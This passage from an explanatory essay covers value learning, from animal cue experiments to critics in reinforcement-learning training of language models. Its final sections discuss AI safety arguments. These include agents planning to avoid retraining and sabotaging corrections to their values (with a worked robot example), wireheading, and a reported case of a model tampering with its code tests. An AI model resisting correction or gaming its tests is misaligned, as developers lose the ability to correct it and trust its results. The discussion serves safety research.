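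After a food loses its worth, an animal that takes the loss into account should respond less to the food's cue, but one that relies on a stored value for the cue should respond as before, because it has not yet experienced a TD error that could lower that value. Psychologists use the same test for learned actions such as pressing a lever, and call an action a habit if it persists after the food has lost its worth.

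*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that approaching the lever persisted after the reward was devalued, but approaching the food tray did not. This suggests that sign-trackers depend more on a stored value and goal-trackers more on what they expect to receive. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* cites several studies that support this difference, but notes that Derman and colleagues have contested it.

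### A disliked cue that becomes attractive

A bodily need can immediately change how an animal responds to a cue. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever and a sound preceded a squirt of salt water into the mouth. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

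Injections then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, before they had tasted salt while deficient. They did not become more interested in the other two levers, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Later that day, the rats received the salty water after the lever and now seemed to like it, but this did not make the lever more attractive. Once their salt levels had recovered, most of the attraction disappeared.

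A single stored value cannot produce this change. If training gave the salt lever a value of −1, that value stays at −1 until the rat experiences a new TD error. Multiplying it by a positive number to represent stronger motivation only changes its size. The rat needs to remember what the lever predicts and evaluate that outcome according to its present needs:

value of the lever = expected amount of salt × present worth of salt

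If the rat expects one unit of salt, and a unit is worth −1 normally and +1 during a deficiency, the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat becomes deficient. TD learning could still supply the expected amount by predicting salt. Robinson and Berridge present their result as evidence against TD models of desire. It rules out models that store only one overall value, but not every use of TD learning.

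Several models include the animal's needs. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* lets the body's current state change the motivation a cue produces, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* uses that state to calculate how useful an outcome is. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the ideal salt level, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls. For a rat that is three units short, one unit of salt reduces the drive from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. For a rat at the ideal level, the same salt raises the drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. To explain the rats' first approach, a model must apply this calculation to the salt the rat expects, because it has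 not yet received any.

Dopamine's role here is uncertain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found the strongest signs of neural activity in several reward-related areas when salt deficiency and the lever occurred together. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That experiment tested the motivation for salt itself, so dopamine could still affect the response to a cue.

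Both sign-trackers and goal-trackers stopped avoiding the salt lever, which makes the devaluation results harder to interpret. If sign-trackers always relied on a stored value, they should have continued to avoid it. Sign-trackers' behaviour may depend on whether a need has appeared or a food has become unpleasant, or on how they learned about the cue.

### Cached values in artificial agents

Stored values, often called cached values, have the same limits in artificial agents. Suppose the can-collecting robot expects five cans in the kitchen, each worth a point, and the designer then changes the reward to −1 per can. The TD critic's estimate for the kitchen stays at 5 and begins to fall only after the robot collects cans under the new rule. This delay results from how the critic stores values, so it occurs whether or not brains use TD learning.

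The pigeons' behaviour is less likely to appear in artificial agents. A standard actor has no inborn tendency to approach whatever the critic assigns a high value, and an actor that keeps exploring should learn to avoid an action that cancels its reward. A designer can create a similar problem by rewarding the robot for standing in a high-value doorway, but then the cause is a faulty reward. An artificial agent also has nothing like salt appetite unless its designer makes the reward depend on an internal condition, such as battery charge.

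A critic could respond to the new reward immediately if it predicted the number of cans separately from the reward for each can. It would multiply five cans by −1 and lower the kitchen's value from 5 to −5. This works only for outcomes the critic already predicts, so it would not help if the designer began to penalise wet floors and the critic had never tracked them. The prediction of five cans also assumes that the robot will keep collecting them. If the robot can enter the kitchen and leave the cans alone, the kitchen's value under the best policy is 0, and the robot has to work out a new policy to find that value.

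## Measurements in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can restart from any point in its own answer, so researchers can compare a critic's estimates with Monte Carlo values at many points in the same episode. Several teams have done this for models that solve mathematics problems. Some of their critics learned without bootstrapping, so the results also help show whether bootstrapping causes the gap between learned values and outcomes.

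### Every token is a step

When a language model writes an answer, each token is one step, and the state is the problem plus the text so far, known as a prefix. If the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, the true value of a prefix is the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there.

Since no token before the last earns a reward, the advantage of a token is simply the change it makes to this chance:

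advantage = v(prefix with the token) − v(prefix without it)

If a wrong line of algebra reduces the chance of success from 60% to 10%, the advantages of its tokens add up to −0.5.

The critic is usually another language model of about the same size, with a final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. PPO, the method in most of these studies, uses λ in both the critic's training targets and the actor's advantage estimates. With λ = 1, the critic learns by Monte Carlo updates towards the final reward R, and the advantage estimate for the next token is R − V(prefix). All the tokens in a response share the same R, so their advantage estimates differ only when the critic's estimates differ.

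### Good overall scores and poor rankings

The earlier finding that critics barely beat chance at ranking steps came from a test by Kazemnejad and colleagues. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, then ran 256 continuations from each to find the best step. For most of training, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model picked the best step about as often as random choice would.

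The critics in these experiments had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates good training. A critic can reach this level and still rank the steps within a solution poorly, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that distinguishes only these two types of problem, and gives every prefix an estimate of 0.95 or 0.05, has an explained variance of 0.81. It cannot rank five steps in the same solution because it gives them all the same value.

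Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success, so a critic could predict most values well and still miss the few steps that mattered. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble text from training, which the critic may have memorised, while later steps are more varied.

To test whether these errors mattered, they replaced the critic with the average outcome of nine continuations and changed nothing else. The resulting models scored higher on two sets of mathematics problems, so the critic's inaccuracy had made training less effective in these experiments. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, each round of training took up to five times as long, but the model reached PPO's best score in a third of the time PPO took.

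### A critic that starts as a reward model

PPO can fail much more severely on problems that require long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a model's accuracy began to fall as soon as training started, while its answers became much shorter. They traced the failure to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and setting λ to 0.95, both of which are common choices.

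A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. A critic copied from it therefore undervalues early prefixes. Its estimate rises as the answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same, and each rise produces a positive TD error.

If the estimate rises by 0.01 per token for this reason alone and λ = 0.95, this adds about 0.20 to the advantage of a token with 100 rises ahead of it, but only about 0.08 to that of a token with ten ahead. Early tokens therefore receive a larger bonus whether or not the answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues measured this link between position and advantage, and attributed the shorter answers to it.

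Low estimates can also favour short answers more directly. Suppose a model can stop now with a 40% chance of being right, or continue to a prefix whose true value is 0.6 but which the critic values at 0.3. With λ = 0, the average target is 0.4 for stopping and 0.3 for continuing, because the target for stopping uses the actual reward and the target for continuing uses the critic's estimate. The actor learns to stop, although continuing is better. An overestimate would have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of an agent that kept waiting instead of finishing.

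The remedy was to train the critic on the outcomes of a fixed actor before reinforcement learning began. Answer length then no longer collapsed, which supports the diagnosis.

Setting λ to 0.95 causes a different problem, because the final reward's direct contribution to the critic's target shrinks by 5% for each token of distance from the end. The contribution is about 0.006 of the reward 100 tokens before the end and about 5 × 10⁻²³ of it 1,000 tokens before. The reward can still affect early estimates through later ones, as in the chain of three cues, but this takes many updates and can pass on errors in the later estimates. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic and kept it below 1 for the actor.

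On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the reported accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 5.6% with PPO to 49.0% with the combined method. However, the PPO run had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, while the run that reached 49.0% had a limit of about 16,000. With the shorter limit for both, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 41.9%.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the critic's λ. A run without separate settings for the actor and critic scored 29.4%. Its results on AIME and a science test are identical to those of a run with λ = 1 for both, so it probably shows how much raising the actor's λ lowers the score, not what happens when a pretrained critic learns with λ = 0.95.

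The results for the actor are clearer. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% when the actor's λ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Some bootstrapping in the actor's advantages therefore helped when the critic learned from actual outcomes.

### When a wrong critic changes what the actor learns

A faulty critic can bias the policy gradient, which is the average direction in which training moves the actor. In the stopping example, a critic that undervalued one prefix made stopping look better than continuing. This contradicts another claim by Yuan and colleagues, that any value function can be used in these advantages without biasing the gradient. If they were right, a faulty critic could make the actor's training noisier but could not favour the wrong behaviour.

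The advantage estimate has two parts:

advantage estimate = weighted average of returns − V(present prefix)

Subtracting the last term, the baseline, does not change the average direction the actor moves, so the proof correctly removes it. But for λ below 1, the weighted average contains the critic's estimates for later prefixes, which depend on the token the model chooses. These estimates remain in the last line of the proof.

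With λ = 0.95 and 101 tokens left, the critic's later estimates carry more than 99% of the weight in the average. The claim therefore holds when λ = 1 or when the later estimates are accurate, but not for every value function at every λ. Scores were better with λ below 1, probably because the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

Suppose a critic overvalues any prefix that contains the phrase "let me check" because that phrase often came before correct answers in training. With λ = 1, the actor gains nothing on average by writing the phrase unless it improves the answer. With a smaller λ, the phrase can receive a positive advantage even if it doesn't improve the answer, and training can make it more common.

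The critic's accuracy matters in practice even when λ = 1. Li and colleagues point out that the critic's errors cancel only on average, so any one batch of responses can leave a substantial error in the update. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far each update can move the actor. An error in the advantage can change which limits apply.

### Estimates that stay flat

Li and colleagues' study of value flattening used λ = 1 throughout. In a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, Monte Carlo values often jumped between nearby points in a response while the critic's estimates barely moved. This happened in both correct and incorrect responses, at every stage of training they examined. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each response.

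They found a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Some of its movement is random, and the value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. When they enlarged the grid but kept the training settings the same, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate, so value flattening is not unique to language. However, the critic also had less data on each square of the larger grid, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of having more states.

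Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One starts from the critic's loss, the squared error that training tries to reduce. Since every token in a response has the same target R, the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

average of (Vₜ − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + average of (Vₜ − V̄)²

Here V̄ is the critic's average estimate over the response. The last term measures how much the estimates vary around that average, so the loss appears to penalise any variation. For a successful response with estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average loss is 0.31, of which 0.25 comes from the average estimate and 0.06 from the variation. A critic that estimated 0.5 at all three points would have a loss of 0.25.

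That comparison covers only one response, however. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success before it writes the decisive line of a solution. Half the time the line is right and success is certain, and half the time it is wrong and failure is certain. These are the losses for a critic that stays at 0.5 and for one that follows the true value:

| Critic | Error of the average | Variation | Total loss |
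|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moves from 0.5 to 1 or 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The accurate critic's loss includes a penalty for variation, but its average estimate is so much closer to the outcome that its total loss is half as large. Wang and colleagues give the general result that, over all the responses a model might write, the true value of each prefix minimises the expected squared error. That error includes the variation term, so the term does not by itself push a critic away from the true values.

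Because a line brings no reward, the Bellman equation makes the value before it equal to the average value after it. A critic that cannot tell a right line from a wrong one therefore does best to keep its estimate at 0.5. Flat estimates may simply mean that the critic has not learned to judge the lines.

The other explanation concerns how the critic learns. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, and Li and colleagues found that training on them changes the critic in very similar ways. The similarity decreases as the prefixes get further apart. A response of 2,000 tokens provides 2,000 training targets but only one outcome. If the model makes a mistake and then reaches the correct answer by luck, the targets before and after the mistake are all 1, so nothing in that response lowers the critic's estimate after the mistake.

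The remedy trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth at 95% in long responses. The critic's error in following changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The critic was trained at those same points, so the measurements don't show whether its estimates improved as much between them.

The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for one with 8 billion parameters. The positions of the points mattered a great deal for the smaller model:

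| Points used to train the critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every token | 37.6% |
| Three random points | 36.6% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7% |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 45.6% |

Training on three random points did no better than training on every token. This is hard to explain if the main problem is a penalty for variation across thousands of tokens, since random points reduce the number of tokens as much as evenly spaced ones do. The loss can also be split in the same way for three points as for 3,000. The results better fit the account based on similar updates, because random points can overlap more than evenly spaced ones.

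Covering the end of a response may also matter. Without the extra point at 95%, the average score was 44.1%, and repetition in the model's responses rose from 1.1% to 18.3%. The remedy may therefore have worked partly by preventing repetition in long responses, as well as by making the estimates less flat.

### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues measured whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992 after this claim, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

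In an 8-billion-parameter model trained with λ = 1, the critic agreed with the Monte Carlo values on the direction of change 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. A critic can score below 50% without having learned the opposite of the truth. For example, if true values rise more often than they fall, a critic whose estimates slowly drift downwards will be wrong more than half the time.

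The proposed critic, TPPO, estimates changes and adds them up. Its form comes from Bayes' rule. If a token is more common in continuations that succeed than in continuations that fail, writing it raises the odds of success:

odds after the token = odds before × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

Suppose the chance of success is 50%, so the odds are 1 to 1. A token that is twice as common in successful continuations raises the odds to 2 to 1, a chance of 67%. Another such token raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the critic can output one number per token, add these numbers up and convert the total back into a probability:

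V(prefix) = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ)

Here σ is the logistic function. An ordinary critic could produce the same estimates, because any series of probabilities between 0 and 1 can be written in this form. The new form only changes which estimates are easy for the critic to learn. The critic still trains on the final outcome alone, and Wang and colleagues note that the learned numbers need not match the true ratios.

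To isolate the effect of the new form, they trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed actor with the same loss. The new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 53.8%), compared with 50.7% (49.3% to 52.1%) for the ordinary one. The intervals overlap slightly. For changes larger than one standard error, the scores were 53.9% and 51.1%.

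Yet models trained with it had much higher average scores on mathematics benchmarks than models trained with PPO. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% compared with 34.6%, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% compared with 37.5%. A two-point gain in predicting direction does not obviously explain gains of 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points.

This may be partly because the critics differed more when the actor was also learning. At the last four of five checkpoints, the new critic was 3.9 to 6.8 points more accurate about direction. A better critic may improve the actor, whose responses then provide better training data for the critic. The test also weights all changes equally, regardless of size, so it can miss an improvement on the few steps that decide a solution.

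Another possible cause is the range of the estimates. Wang and colleagues report that the new critic's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's in those four checkpoints. This isn't strong evidence of better credit assignment, because with λ = 1 the advantage is R − V. If a critic's estimates always lie between 0 and 1, every token in a correct response has a positive advantage and every token in a wrong one has a negative advantage, however inaccurate the estimates are.

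The Monte Carlo reference advantages have the same signs, except that they are 0 when every continuation ends like the original response. An ordinary PPO critic can estimate a value of 1.1 for a prefix of a correct response, which makes the advantage negative. The higher agreement could therefore come from keeping estimates within the possible range, or from having fewer prefixes whose outcome is already certain. It doesn't necessarily mean that the critic identified the good and bad steps.

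The limited range probably explains only part of the benchmark gains. When Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary critic the same limits and loss as the new critic, it did better than standard PPO but worse than the new critic. The new critic also failed when they trained it with a squared-error loss, so the choice of loss matters too.

The size of the gains also depends on how well the PPO baseline performs. Li and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as Wang and colleagues and tested on an almost identical set of seven benchmarks. They reached 48.5% with ordinary PPO, higher than the 45.9% that Wang and colleagues reached with the improved critic. This shows that other choices can matter as much as the critic, but not that one method is better, because the teams trained on different problems. The two studies also share several authors, so they are not fully independent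 evidence that critics fail to follow changes in value.

### Larger critics and critics that reason first

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics detect errors that smaller ones miss. Their critics had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and all learned from the final outcomes of the same fixed actor, again with λ = 1. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds and compared each critic's estimates with the average outcome of 16 continuations.

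The critics' average error was similar at every size and varied widely between seeds. Within this range, critics probably do not fail simply because they are too small. The reference values were noisy, since 16 continuations give a standard error of 0.125 when the true value is 0.5, but the same noise affected critics of every size.

Shan and colleagues propose that an ordinary critic does too little computation. It reads a prefix and outputs a number after a fixed number of internal steps, however hard the problem is. Theorists have constructed decision problems in which finding the value requires long sequential calculations. Under a widely believed assumption, no network of fixed depth can perform these calculations in general. These problems are worst cases, and nobody has shown that judging an unfinished mathematics solution is one of them. The result is a reason to try critics that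 take more steps, but it does not prove that ordinary critics have reached their limit.

Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, which the program converts into a value between 0 and 1. It first learned the format from examples written by GPT-5, then trained on real outcomes with the reward

1 − (R − estimate)²

This critic had a lower error at every size, its error fell as it got larger, and different seeds gave more similar results. It was also better at choosing the best of several possible next segments of a solution:

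| Options | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Here the ordinary critic did better than chance, whereas the one Kazemnejad and colleagues tested did not for most of its training. The two studies used different models, data and training methods. Each reference value came from 32 continuations, so even a perfect critic would probably score below 100%.

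Reasoning alone did not produce accurate values. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic with 8 billion parameters, even though GPT-5 was also given the actor's size and average success rate. The value of a partial solution depends on the policy that continues it, so the critic has to learn whether this particular actor is likely to complete it, which requires more than seeing that it can be completed. The trained critic learned most of this from the actor's outcomes, since removing the details about the actor from its instructions raised its error only to 0.058.

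The actor improved less than the critic's accuracy did. The model trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs with an ordinary critic pretrained on outcomes, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, averaged between 50.4% and 51.2%. Shan and colleagues trained only one model with the reasoning critic, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Each round with the reasoning critic also took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO.

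### Training without a critic

Many developers avoid these problems by using no critic at all. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same problem, and training compares their rewards:

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in a correct response has an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in a wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation.

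GRPO has no critic, so it needs less memory and computation than PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that the critic for a model with 7 billion parameters uses 112 gigabytes of memory during training, and Shan and colleagues estimate that GRPO uses about 60% as much computation per round as PPO. GRPO also avoids the errors of a learned value estimate, which can start out too low, lag behind the actor or depend on a misleading cue.

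GRPO's drawback is that every token in a response gets the same credit. If a model gets the first nine steps of a problem right and the tenth wrong, GRPO makes all ten less likely. The correct steps can still become more likely over many responses, because responses that contain them succeed more often, but this takes more samples. If all eight responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

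GRPO's average reward plays the same role as a critic that gives every prefix in a response the same value. A critic with flat estimates therefore has little advantage over GRPO, which may be why PPO and GRPO often perform similarly. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GRPO scored 39.3% and PPO 37.6% with the smaller model, and GRPO scored 47.9% and PPO 48.5% with the larger one. But a bad critic can be much worse than none. On AIME with the shorter token limit, Yuan and colleagues measured 35.8% for GRPO, 5.6% for ordinary PPO and 41.9% for PPO with their improved critic.

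Extra continuations can replace a critic if detailed credit assignment is worth the added computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that running four continuations from each segment requires about 4.3 times as much computation per round as PPO.

### What remains when bootstrapping is gone

Critics trained with λ = 1 stayed flat in the experiments by Li and colleagues, moved in the wrong direction about half the time in those by Wang and colleagues, and did not improve reliably with size in those by Shan and colleagues. None of these critics learned from its own later estimates, so a large gap between learned and true values can arise without bootstrapping, even on the problems used for training.

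Training a critic on real outcomes removes errors that come from the targets, but it does not ensure that the critic can identify which line of a solution changed the result. With a single outcome for thousands of tokens, a critic can reduce much of its error by estimating the problem's difficulty and the response's general quality.

These studies leave open how much bootstrapping adds to the gap, because both Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared several values of λ for the actor but kept the critic's at 1. The test proposed for CoinRun, with critics that differ only in λ, would help. The actor would have to stay fixed, because a critic that changes the actor also changes the true values it is supposed to predict.

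## Whether the learned value function becomes the agent's goal

The critics in the language-model experiments supplied value estimates for training but did not select the words, so their errors could affect an answer only through what the actor learned. An agent that plans can use value estimates more directly, by imagining several courses of action, scoring each one and carrying out the highest-scoring one. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as the human brain does, argues that such an agent pursues whatever its value function rates highly, even if the reward turns out to be low. His case rests mostly on reasoning and on comparisons with people, and other researchers dispute parts of it.

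### How a planning agent uses its estimates

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent that learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of its actions. The agent also learns to predict rewards and values, as the game-playing program MuZero does. It cannot ask the real reward function about an event it only imagines, and finds out the reward when the event happens. The score of an imagined plan of n steps therefore contains only learned quantities:

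score = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿV(Sₙ)

Here r̂ is a predicted reward and Sₙ is the state where the imagined plan stops. The real reward has its effect later, when a TD error changes the estimates the agent will use next time.

In the earlier test, the can-collecting robot's critic gave 4.4 to a kitchen with no cans and 0.7 to a meeting room with five, although the true values are 0 and 5. A robot that chose between plans by these estimates would drive to the kitchen and find nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary learning would lower the kitchen's value to 2.2, 1.1 and 0.55 over three visits, so the wrong value would decide the robot's first three trips, and the robot would then try the meeting room.

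Byrnes compares the system to an agent with desires and a "little demon", representing the learning rule, that edits them. If the agent values an event at 10 and the reward is −5, the rule lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time, which may not be what caused the bad result. The agent can make its estimates agree with one another by imagining events, but only the learning rule connects them to real rewards. Agreement among the estimates, like a low Bellman error, does not make them accurate.

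### A predictor that trains on its own output

Byrnes bases his picture of this agent on a theory of the brain from his series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The theory's basic component is a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to output a signal a fraction of a second before the signal arrives. A long-term predictor is the same circuit with its output fed back into the signal it learns from. While the situation stays the same and no outside information arrives, the output is its own target, so there is no error and the circuit doesn't change. When the body supplies real information, such as the taste of food, the circuit receives an error and learns.

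TD(0) works in nearly the same way, using the next estimate as the target until a reward arrives. But TD learning adds the reward to the next estimate, so it learns the sum of future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to a switch, in which real information replaces the prediction and the circuit learns the next real signal, whenever it comes. If a reward of 1 is due soon and a reward of 3 later, TD learning without discounting settles on 4 and the switch on 1. The two agree in a game of Go, where the only reward comes at the end. Byrnes prefers the switch because people do not remember 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe as twice as bad as 20 seconds.

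The theory also suggests how a value could reach the first cue without spreading slowly back along the chain. Someone who feels cold thinks of a sweater, spends 30 seconds walking upstairs and then enjoys the warmth. The idea of the sweater is present throughout, so one update at the end can raise the value of the idea, and with it the value of the first step. Similarly, if cues A, B and C in the three-cue chain shared a feature, the reward after C would raise all three estimates in the first episode.

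Byrnes cites evidence from neuroscience and psychology for this model, but it remains a hypothesis. He describes a student whose fear of heights disappeared after about 15 minutes at the top of a ladder. He attributes the change to the brainstem overriding a prediction of danger, but admits that this explanation feels like speculation.

### Errors that correction reaches too late

In the book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a way to direct powerful reinforcement learning agents. A neural network would turn a user's request into a reward based on measurements. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the reward over time.

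Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the reward could be wrong, since an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. His second objection applies even to a perfect reward. The agent chooses plans using its learned values, which are least reliable for inventive plans unlike anything in training, and TD learning corrects those values only after the agent has carried out the plan. This delay does little harm if the plan was a wasted trip to the kitchen, but the correction comes too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function.

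Byrnes's main example is people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would bring a great deal of reward in the brain. Some people go further and change the reward itself, by taking disulfiram for alcoholism or naltrexone for opioid addiction. In his terms, the value function has prevailed over the reward function. Most people would call this wise, but a programmer who wrote the reward function would have lost control over what the agent pursues.

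Developers who see an agent misbehave can switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this a great approach for today's agents and expects it to keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once agents can anticipate the developers' intervention and plan around it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch.

Suppose the robot learns that engineers will retrain it tomorrow to visit meeting rooms, and that it has 100 trips ahead. If it scores every trip by its present estimates, it gives the future with retraining a total of 70 and the future without retraining 440. Any plan to avoid retraining therefore scores higher than accepting it, as long as the plan itself lowers the total by less than 370. The real returns would be 500 with retraining and 0 without.

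This result depends on the robot misjudging its future after the engineers correct it. If its world model predicted that each meeting room would bring 5 points, and it scored plans by predicted reward, it would prefer retraining. An agent that knows a correction is coming will therefore resist it only if it also keeps giving a low score to what it would do afterwards.

In the older post on desires, Byrnes expected an agent that understood its own learning rule to sabotage it by default, unless its training had made it value being corrected. The 2026 revision, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, limits the claim to agents with preferences about the distant future, which create the pressure to protect one's values, gain resources and avoid being switched off. An agent need not have such preferences, but Byrnes doubts that avoiding them would be a useful plan, because he expects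 that an agent without them would achieve little and that a less careful company would build one that had them. These claims are forecasts, and his evidence that an agent can block corrections to its values is human behaviour. He reports no experiment in which an artificial agent did so.

### What it means for a value function to be right

Byrnes sometimes writes as if the value function should copy the reward function. In the discussion of his earlier post *My AGI Threat Model*, a commenter objected that the two should differ. If an agent earns reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent is about to go down. The value function should instead solve the planning problem defined by the reward and world model, as the Bellman equation requires.

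Byrnes accepted the correction and agreed to compare values with the expected sum of rewards instead. His argument still holds, because learned values can also differ from that sum. The commenter also suggested a stricter standard than average accuracy, which is that the value function should almost never make a catastrophically bad prediction. A planning agent needs something like this standard because it searches for the plan with the highest score. If the values of 1,000 plans are nearly exact and one bad plan's estimate is 100 too high, the average error is only about 0.1, but the agent may choose the bad plan.

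The commenter also proposed giving the planner direct access to the reward function, so that it could score imagined events without learning to predict reward. Byrnes replied that an agent in a complicated world cannot do this when the reward depends on something like whether a person will be pleased.

### Whether the agent would seek reward itself

An agent might also come to value the reward signal itself, and take control of that signal if it could. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals could stimulate their own brains. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. He expects learning to produce at most the weak drive, and gives three reasons why it might not produce even that.

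There are three reasons an agent might not come to value its reward signal. First, credit may go mainly to events just before the reward. Second, the learning rule may favour simple features of what the agent senses over abstract ideas such as "my reward signal". The third reason is the blocking effect known from animal experiments. For example, a child learns early that candy brings reward. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain accompany it, but candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error is left to give those signals value.

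Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues more broadly that training will not generally produce reward optimizers, which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to occur again, and these are usually about the task. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Training does not strengthen thoughts about the button unless they already influence what the robot does.

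Turner answers the usual reply, that training selects agents for high reward, by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that the convergence theorems don't settle the question because they assume that the agent tries everything, and an agent that never tries a drug never learns its value from experience.

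Turner also expects a capable agent to leave the reward button alone. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and that less rubbish would then end up in the bin. Byrnes worries that an agent with bad values could use the same foresight to protect them. For example, an agent that had mistakenly learned to value kitchens could prevent an engineer from correcting the mistake.

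In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to agents that learn a policy without a world model, including those trained with PPO. He thinks the main lessons carry over to planning agents, but Byrnes's claim about value functions does not follow from the essay. Turner thinks goals are spread through whatever training has strengthened, whereas Byrnes locates them in an identifiable part of the program, the part that scores plans.

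The main critical reply to the essay accepts that trained policies may not be pure optimizers of anything. But it argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. It also argues that limited exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion always went together in practice.

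As with the cheese that was rarely away from its corner, the result may depend on how long training continues. If reward and the task seldom diverge, training that stops slightly short of the best possible return may produce an agent that pursues either one. According to another reply in the same discussion, the order of learning also matters, because an agent may adopt the task as its goal while the task and reward still coincide, and may control its own situation by the time they diverge.

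Neither side has settled this by experiment. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check its code, and Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, cited this as a real case of reward-seeking. He also stressed that this was compatible with Turner's point that reward does not by definition become the goal. A model that tampers with tests may be pursuing reward or may have learned to value passing tests, and it would behave the same way on those tasks in either case.

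### Whether better learners have more accurate values

Another response to Byrnes is that stronger learning methods will have more accurate values. *What Values May an AI Learn?* analyses an imagined chatbot with a separate critic that takes the system's internal predictions as input. The critic tends to learn whatever is both simple for a neural network and good at predicting reward, and its predictions improve with more training.

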